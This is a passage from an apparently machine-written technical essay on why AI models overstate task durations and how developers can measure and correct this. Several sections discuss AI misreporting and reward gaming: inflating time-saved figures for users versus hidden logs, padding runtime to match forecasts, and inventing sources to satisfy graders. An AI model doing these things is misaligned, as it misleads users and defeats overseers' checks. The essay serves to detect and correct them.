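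This test needs many more votes than the reward model test. If raters pick the larger figure 52.5% of the time when it is double the smaller one, they should pick it about 55% of the time when it is four times as large. Detecting that 55% preference takes about 800 votes, and detecting a difference of five percentage points between the two groups takes about 1,600 votes in each group. With 300 votes per feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues could reliably detect only preferences about eight percentage points or more from an even split.

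Showing raters two answers that differ only in one number also draws attention to that number, which they might never notice in ordinary preference data. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that this effect may explain why their raters responded differently to some features in edited pairs than in the training data. One solution is to show each rater only one version, next to an unrelated answer to the same request, and compare how often each version wins. This is closer to real rating but needs even more votes.

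### A summary for the user and a data field

In the last test, the tester looks for the effect in the finished model. After an agent completes a task, the tester copies the session. In one copy, the agent writes the user a closing summary that includes an estimate of how long the work would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the other, it enters its estimate in a field called "human effort in minutes" in a log the user won't see.

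The prompt Liu and colleagues used for human effort is a good template for the data field. Its example durations could anchor the estimate, so a tester should either leave them out or use them in both copies.

If the summaries for users average 9 hours and the data fields for the log average 6, the model gives users figures 1.5 times as large. Ordinary wording changes moved the estimates that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko collected by about a tenth or less, so they would not explain a gap this large. But a summary differs from a data field in format as well as in who reads it, so the tester should also ask for a written summary for the log and a bare number for the user. If only the format matters, both written summaries will have higher figures than the bare numbers.

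Both copies should also present the work as the agent's own. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. If the summary described the agent's own work but the data field described someone else's, a researcher could mistake this effect for an attempt to impress the user.

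People write more favourably for clients than for internal records, and a model could have learned this habit from text, so a gap between the summary and the data field doesn't prove that preference training caused it. Running the test on successive checkpoints would help separate the two explanations. If the summary's figure is 1.1 times the data field's before preference training and 1.5 times afterwards, the training is the likely cause. If both figures rise together, the model has learned to give larger estimates in general, and comparing the two only on the finished model would miss this.

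### What outsiders can test

Outsiders can run versions of all four tests on open models. *Olmo 3* (2025) came with every checkpoint and all the data from each stage of training. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists public checkpoints from before and after DPO for models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Olmo 3.1 32B. Most of these model families were trained with DPO, but *Coopshift* (2026) also lists a few trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, such as InternLM2 7B.

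Models that have only learned to predict text are the hardest to include, because they may not answer a question at all. Nakkiran and colleagues dealt with this by putting five worked examples in every prompt, but examples that contain durations could pull the estimates towards those figures. Running the test with two sets of examples, one with short durations and one with long, would show how much the examples affect the estimates. The chat format could also affect the results. When Huang and colleagues removed it from their prompts to three finished models, the number of confident errors fell by 47% to 83%. The most important comparison doesn't need worked examples, because it is between the checkpoints just before and just after preference training, and both can answer ordinary questions.

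A more serious problem is that checkpoints differ in more than feedback, because the preference stage also introduces new requests and example answers. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) cautions that its comparisons of public checkpoints "do not isolate the effect of an individual training objective".

Researchers can test this by training copies of a model in ways that differ in only one respect. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained the same small model on identical data by imitation, reinforcement learning and DPO, and the model's confidence best distinguished right answers from wrong ones after imitation. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) varied only the reward, and rewards that favoured overconfidence generally produced more overconfident models. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled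 authorship judgements to otherwise identical training data. Judgements of newspaper and textbook texts improved, but judgements of chat messages were reversed, so even accurate training examples can have the wrong effect on other kinds of text.

For time estimates, a researcher could train one copy of a model on ordinary preference data and another on the same data with each duration randomly halved or doubled. The random changes would weaken any link between a duration's size and the rater's choice. If the first copy gives larger estimates, that link is the likely cause. Few answers in ordinary data state a duration, so the researcher would probably have to add some that do.

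Outsiders rarely have access to an AI company's own reward model, so they can't run the edited-duration test on the one that shaped Claude or GPT. They can use open reward models such as those Fein and colleagues tested, but these may have different biases. A model trained with DPO has no separate reward model, though its probabilities imply one:

implied reward = β × [log probability of the answer after DPO − log probability before DPO]

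Here β is a constant from training. Leng and colleagues tested an open DPO model in this role and found that it favoured high confidence scores, as ordinary reward models did. For durations, though, the formula measures how far training moved the model towards larger figures, not what the raters preferred. To study the raters' preferences, an outsider could train a reward model on the released data or, more simply, find the pairs where both answers state a duration and count how often raters preferred the answer with the longer duration.

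Outsiders can still compare a closed model's summaries with data fields and show people edited answers, but only the company can connect those results to its own reward model and checkpoints. Results from open models may not apply to closed ones, because the open models are smaller and some may have learned from AI judges' preferences instead of people's.

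## How developers can check and correct time estimates

A developer can correct a model's time estimates without knowing why they are wrong. This takes a reference set of tasks with measured completion times, the model's estimates for the same tasks, and simple arithmetic. Collecting the times takes the most work, and a careless shortcut in doing so can invalidate the correction.

### Building the reference set

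Before timing anyone, the developer should write down what the estimate refers to. "Working time for one of our engineers who knows this code, without AI, from opening the ticket to merging the change" is specific enough to measure if everyone also agrees whether code review, meetings and waiting count. The model's prompt should use the same definition, because otherwise the correction will partly reflect a difference in wording.

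The tasks should be a random sample of the work people want estimates for. If engineers choose them, they may choose self-contained jobs that are easy to time. Someone who fits the definition then does each task without AI and logs when they start, pause and finish. If they give up after eight hours, the attempt should be recorded as "more than eight hours", because dropping it would make long tasks look shorter than they are.

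### Why memory is a poor substitute

Engineers' estimates of how long past jobs took, or would have taken without AI, are easier to collect but can be badly wrong. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) found this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a randomised trial for METR. In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

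| Source | Change in completion time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast before each task | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% shorter |
| Measured | 19% longer (95% interval: 2% to 39% longer) |

Suppose a task took one of these developers an hour with AI. If AI had shortened the task by 20%, as the developers believed, it would have taken 75 minutes without AI, but the measured effect implies about 50 minutes. A reference set built from such beliefs would overstate human effort by about half, even if the developers knew exactly how long they had worked with AI. A model that overestimated by the same amount would appear accurate when checked against that set.

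The developers were much better at judging which tasks were bigger. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, with and without AI. Memory may therefore be good enough to sort tasks into small and large, but not to measure a bias.

The measured times in the trial were also self-reported, but the developers reported them separately for each task and usually recorded their screens, so the researchers could check many of the reports against video. A reference set can use self-reported times, but they need to be recorded when the work is done and have some independent check.

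The trial doesn't show that current AI slows people down, because the tools are old and experts on huge, familiar projects have less to gain than most programmers. In a second experiment, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for ten of the original developers and by 4% for 47 new ones. Both intervals include zero, ranging from 38% shorter to 9% longer for the original developers and from 15% shorter to 9% longer for the new ones.

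METR considers these new figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the blogger TFD (2026), reanalyzes the data and estimates that AI reduced the time taken by 6% overall, and by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. The largest estimated reduction for any one developer was 25%, though the highest of 57 estimates is likely to be partly due to chance.

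Time logs were also a problem in the second experiment, because developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, and some found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoided this by giving everyone eight hours of active human time for the same job, which was to speed up a model-training script. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight. The study compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how long the job would take a person without AI, but a reference set could measure active time in the same way.

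### Fitting a correction

The developer should save the model's estimates before anyone knows the measured times, using a fresh session for each task and only the information the model will have in real use. The people being timed shouldn't see the estimates, since someone who sees an estimate of two hours may stretch the work to fill it. Early estimates also helped correct the results of the METR trial, where tasks done with AI took 34% longer in the raw data. The participants' forecasts showed that those tasks happened to be slightly harder, and adjusting for this reduced the slowdown to 19%.

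Here is an invented example with eight software tasks:

| Task | Model's estimate | Measured time | Estimate ÷ measured | Corrected estimate | Corrected ÷ measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a date format | 30 min | 10 min | 3.0 | 10 min | 1.0 |
| Stop a duplicate email | 1 h | 15 min | 4.0 | 24 min | 1.6 |
| Repair a failing test | 1 h | 40 min | 1.5 | 24 min | 0.6 |
| Fix a login error | 2 h | 30 min | 4.0 | 56 min | 1.9 |
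| Add an export button | 2 h | 1 h 30 min | 1.3 | 56 min | 0.6 |
| Add a password reset page | 4 h | 1 h 20 min | 3.0 | 2 h 9 min | 1.6 |
| Connect a payment service | 4 h | 5 h | 0.8 | 2 h 9 min | 0.4 |
| Build a reporting page | 8 h | 4 h | 2.0 | 4 h 57 min | 1.2 |

The bias factor of the raw estimates is 2.15 and their typical deviation is 2.28. The bias factor is 2.9 for the four repairs and 1.6 for the four new features. It also falls as estimates get longer, from 2.6 for estimates of an hour or less to 1.7 for estimates of four hours or more. With so few tasks, we can't tell whether task type or estimate length causes the difference in bias, because the repairs also have the shorter estimates. Developers would need more long repairs and short features to separate the two effects.

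The correction comes from a straight line fitted to the logarithms, with actual time predicted from the estimate, since the estimate is all the developer will have for a new task:

log(measured time) = intercept + slope × log(estimate)

For these tasks the slope is 1.21, and the line works out as

corrected estimate in minutes = 24 × (original estimate in hours)^1.21

This removes the average bias and reduces the typical deviation to 1.58. A formula that uses only the estimate can't correct most of the remaining error. The model estimated four hours for both the password page and the payment service, so both get the same corrected figure, but one took 80 minutes and the other five hours. Telling them apart would require more information about the tasks.

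A line nearly always looks good on the data used to fit it, so the next step is to test it on tasks that weren't used in the fitting. The table also includes a simpler correction, dividing every estimate by 2.15.

| Unused task | Model's estimate | Measured time | Fitted line | Estimate ÷ 2.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a search query | 1 h | 30 min | 24 min | 28 min |
| Repair a file import | 2 h | 25 min | 56 min | 56 min |
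| Add a comments page | 4 h | 3 h 20 min | 2 h 9 min | 1 h 52 min |
| Build a booking calendar | 8 h | 3 h | 4 h 57 min | 3 h 43 min |
| Typical deviation | 2.35 | | 1.63 | 1.52 |

Both corrections help, but the simple division does slightly better. Eight tasks are too few to estimate the slope reliably (its 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.8), so the fitted line may reflect noise. Dividing by the bias factor is safer until there is enough data to show that the slope differs from 1.

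The bias factor is uncertain too, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 3.5. Timing 50 tasks with the same scatter would narrow the interval to about 18% either side of the estimate. Timing one person on each of 50 two-hour tasks would cost $15,000 at the $150 an hour that Becker and colleagues paid their developers.

A line fitted to logarithms also predicts a typical time, so adding up its predictions gives too low a total for a budget. The eight corrected estimates add up to 12.1 hours, but the tasks took 13.4 hours. To estimate a project total, the developer can multiply the corrected sum by 13.4 ÷ 12.1, or 1.11.

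### Examples in the prompt

A developer could also show the model some of the measured times instead of correcting its estimates afterwards. This takes almost no extra work once the reference set exists. In Anthropic's ticket test, ten examples barely changed the correlations, but they may have reduced the average bias, which is the main reason to include examples.

Examples can also mislead the model by anchoring its estimates, especially if most of them are short tasks or most are long ones. It is better to choose examples that span the range of real tasks, and to do so before seeing which ones give the best results. Example tasks can't also serve as test tasks. A developer can combine examples with a correction by fitting the correction to estimates made with the examples in place, but must refit it if the examples change.

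### Rules about which work to count

Some overestimates come from counting work that a person wouldn't have done. Deng's transcript study for METR gave its judge model detailed rules for estimating only the net successful result of a coding session. The judge had to exclude:

- tasks that failed, going by the user's explicit disapproval
- agent overhead, such as configuring agents or searching for an earlier session
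- work the user abandoned by switching to a different request
- explanations of code that the agent had just written, since a person who wrote the code wouldn't need them
- repairs to trivial bugs that the agent had introduced and an experienced engineer would have avoided
- the writing of long planning documents, as opposed to the thinking needed to reach the design.

Suppose a user asks for a search filter. The agent writes a ten-page plan, builds the filter, fixes a bug it introduced and explains the result. Under these rules, the judge should count only the time an engineer would need to choose the design and build the working filter. If the user then switched to a different filter, the judge should count no time for the first one.

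A model may not follow a rule in its prompt. METR used a worked example to instruct the judge to give zero minutes when the agent fails and the user leaves, but the judge still tended to assume success unless the user complained. The prompt may have contributed to this, because it also listed moving to a new topic without complaint as a sign of success. Checking whether the code was still in the project a week later would be more reliable than guessing from the conversation.

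These rules also can't fix a wrong assumption about how fast engineers work. The judge could leave out every unnecessary step and still estimate twice the right time for the filter. Rules and a fitted correction therefore correct different errors, and it makes sense to apply the rules first.

Taking the median of several models' estimates is another inexpensive option. Epoch AI used medians to reduce noise in its effort estimates and grouped the results into broad ranges. A median protects against one model's odd answer, but it will still be too high if all the models overestimate. Epoch acknowledges that it had no comparison with engineers working without AI.

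### A timer outside the agent

A developer can measure an agent's runtime. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran their timer outside the agent's container, so the agent could neither see nor change the recorded time. If a closing summary includes the runtime, the developer can take the figure from such a timer instead of asking the model for an estimate.

Giving the agent a clock is less reliable, because the agent has to check it. In one test, Fable 5.1 had a clock and was asked to work for 75 seconds. It thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock, counted the 75 seconds from that point, and answered after 15 minutes. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also describe earlier work called TicToc, in which agents failed to account for the age of their information even when they had timestamps.

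Developers can use timings of past runs to correct forecasts of future runs, in the same way as they use human times. Run timings are far easier to collect, since every run adds a measurement. But a timer records elapsed time, including any time the agent spends waiting or paused. It also doesn't measure how long a person would need.

### Inferring human time from which models succeed

BRIDGE, the method that Liu and colleagues developed, estimates human effort without asking a model for a number. It starts from a table of which models solved which tasks. If only the strongest models solve a task, it is probably hard, and hard tasks usually take people longer. The method turns this into numbers with a formula from educational testing:

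probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of succeeding. If a is 1 and the task is one unit harder, the chance falls to 27%. A statistical program finds the values of a, b and θ that best fit the table of successes and failures.

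Difficulty has no natural unit, so Liu and colleagues linked it to hours using METR's tasks, 170 in all, which have human times:

log(human time) = slope × b + intercept

Difficulty explained 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time, and each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the time by about 2.26. The difficulty scores were also stable when the researchers deleted half of the recorded results at random. The new scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the originals.

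BRIDGE therefore still needs some timed tasks, though fewer. Its estimates also reproduce whatever is unusual about the times used to calibrate it. METR timed newcomers to each task, so BRIDGE will overstate how long a maintainer would take. A company could refit the second formula with its own measured times.

BRIDGE suits benchmarks better than everyday tickets, because it needs many models to attempt the same task and a reliable way to tell whether they succeeded. Liu and colleagues left out security puzzles that no model had solved, since their difficulty scores would be unreliable. Tasks that every model solves have a similar problem, and they will become more common as models improve. Difficulty also doesn't always predict time. Renaming something consistently across 300 files could take a person all day but be trivial for an agent, so BRIDGE would underestimate the time a person needs.

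### Ranges and how often they are right

Even a well-corrected estimate can be off by a factor of 1.5 or more, so a single figure looks more precise than it is. In the worked example, a two-hour estimate becomes 56 minutes after correction. If the errors follow a bell curve on a log scale, an 80% range for a new task with that estimate runs from 23 minutes to 2 hours 17 minutes. With more data, the developer can avoid that assumption by dividing measured time by corrected estimate for each task in the reference set, then multiplying a new corrected estimate by the 10th and 90th percentiles of those ratios to get the ends of its range.

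Developers also need to check the ranges on tasks they didn't use to set them. If the ranges are accurate, about 40 out of 50 such tasks should fall inside their 80% ranges, though chance could put the count anywhere from about 34 to 45. Ranges that are too wide for repairs and too narrow for new features can look right overall, so it helps to check each type of task separately. A developer could instead let the model choose its own range, but that range needs the same check, since few of the token ranges in Lin and colleagues' study were accurate.

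Counting hits isn't sufficient, since a range from one minute to one year would nearly always be right. The interval score, a standard measure in forecasting, also penalises width. For an 80% range it is

score = width + 10 × (distance by which the actual time falls outside the range)

Lower scores are better. Measured in doublings, a range of 1 to 4 hours has a width of 2. If the task takes 8 hours, the range misses by one doubling, which adds a penalty of 10 for a score of 12. A range of 30 minutes to 8 hours has a width of 4 and no miss, so it scores 4.

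This score rewards honest ranges. Raising the top of the range slightly adds that amount to the width, but reduces the penalty by ten times as much whenever the task takes longer than the top. Raising it therefore lowers the expected score as long as the chance of a longer time is above 10%. A model gets its best expected score by giving the range that, by its own estimate, has a 10% chance of a miss at each end.

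### When to leave out the time saved

A closing summary usually shouldn't estimate how much time the agent saved. It can report what the agent finished, what it left undone and how long it ran, all of which someone can check. An estimate of time saved has a basis only if the developer has measured times for similar work and knows how long the user spent with the agent. The summary could then state, for example, that similar changes took engineers between one and four hours, and let the user judge how much time was saved.

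The user's time should include later repairs. METR reviewed 15 code changes that an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written for real issues, and found none ready to merge. Four had passed the maintainers' tests, but METR guessed that those would still need an average of 26 minutes of fixing. The maintainers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on the issues, so claiming that the agent saved all of that time would overstate the saving by about a third of that time, before counting the time spent on instructions. Newer models probably leave less to fix, but developers can't tell how much from the tests alone.

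Even an accurate estimate of time saved can give the wrong impression of how much AI has helped. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. People may use AI to build things that would have taken days without it but that they didn't much need. METR also looked at seven people who had reported tenfold or greater gains in value on at least two questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

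Leaving out a baseless claim about time savings could lower a response's rating if raters treat the missing figure as a refusal. Hosking and colleagues found that raters dislike refusals more than factual errors. A developer who wants models to omit such claims may therefore have to change the grading as well as the instructions.

### Training and grading

The interval score could also serve as a reward in training, provided that there is a measured time for each task. Simpler rules can teach the wrong lesson. To reward experts for predicting the result of the METR trial, Becker and colleagues offered most of them a payment of

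max($0, $50 × (1 − (true answer − guess)²))

where the answer was the ratio of the time without AI to the time with it. Suppose an expert thought there was a 70% chance that the ratio would be 0.8 and a 30% chance that it would be 3. Without the floor at zero, the best guess would be the average, 1.46. With the floor, a guess of 0.8 has an expected payment of $35, compared with about $20 for 1.46, so the expert does better by ignoring the less likely outcome. Becker and colleagues acknowledge the flaw and chose the rule for simplicity. A grader that gives every badly wrong duration the same zero would similarly teach a model to ignore the risk of a long overrun.

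Runtime is the easiest duration to train on, because a timer can measure every run. But the agent controls its own runtime, so it can make its forecasts come true. If it forecasts 20 minutes and is rewarded for accuracy, it can finish the task in five minutes and wait for the other 15. Keeping forecasts and runs in separate sessions helps, but over many rounds of training an agent could still learn to make all its runs last a predictable time, so the reward should also favour finishing promptly.

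Measured times for human work are harder to get. A few hundred timed tasks are enough to check a model's estimates, but a model trained on them could memorise the answers. The developer should keep all tasks from some projects out of training and use them for the final test, because tasks from the same project may share details that reveal the answer.

Training may be able to improve time estimates, since Leng and colleagues made a model's stated confidence more accurate by retraining the reward model. But their work, like the 2026 experiments on reward functions and training methods, dealt with whether an answer is correct, not how long a task takes. A time estimate is harder to score because it has to be compared with a measured time, and few such measurements exist. *Timely Machine* (2026), which Ofengenden and Andriushchenko discuss, includes time in its reward, but it rewards models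 for using their whole time budget, not for forecasting how long they need.

A developer without measured times can still stop graders from rewarding invented ones. The simplest method is to remove claims about time saved from each answer before the grader reads it, so that they can't directly affect the score. The developer can also instruct the grader to count any such figure without a stated source as an error. This discourages unsupported claims more strongly, but it depends on the grader following the instruction, and a model might learn to invent sources.

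Removing the figures also has drawbacks. The model could replace "this saved you three days" with "this was a huge undertaking", which may raise its score just as much. And when a user has asked for an estimate, removing it would delete the answer. After either change, the developer can double and halve the durations in a sample of answers and check whether the scores still change.

### When a correction goes out of date

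A correction applies only to the model, prompt and kind of work it was calculated for. GPT-5.6 Sol's runtime forecasts were about three times the actual runtime, so dividing them by three would have removed the average bias. GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were only 1.4 times the actual runtime, so if the developer had switched to Astra and kept dividing by three, the typical forecast would have been less than half the actual runtime. Runtime corrections can also become inaccurate without a change of model, for example when the provider starts running the same model faster.

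Updating a correction for human effort to suit a new model takes much less work than creating one, because the measured times stay the same. The developer asks the new model to estimate the same reference tasks. If its estimates average 0.8 times the old ones, the bias factor in the worked example falls from 2.15 to 1.72. The developer can also refit the slope and ranges without timing any tasks again. The reference tasks should stay private, because a model that has seen their times in training will estimate them more accurately than new work.

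The human times will eventually need replacing too, which may become difficult. Some developers in METR's second experiment were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. If engineers lose practice, the same task could take them longer without AI in 2028 than in 2025, and a model's overestimate would look more accurate even though the model hadn't improved. Each measured time should therefore be dated, and new timings should include some old tasks to check whether people have slowed down.
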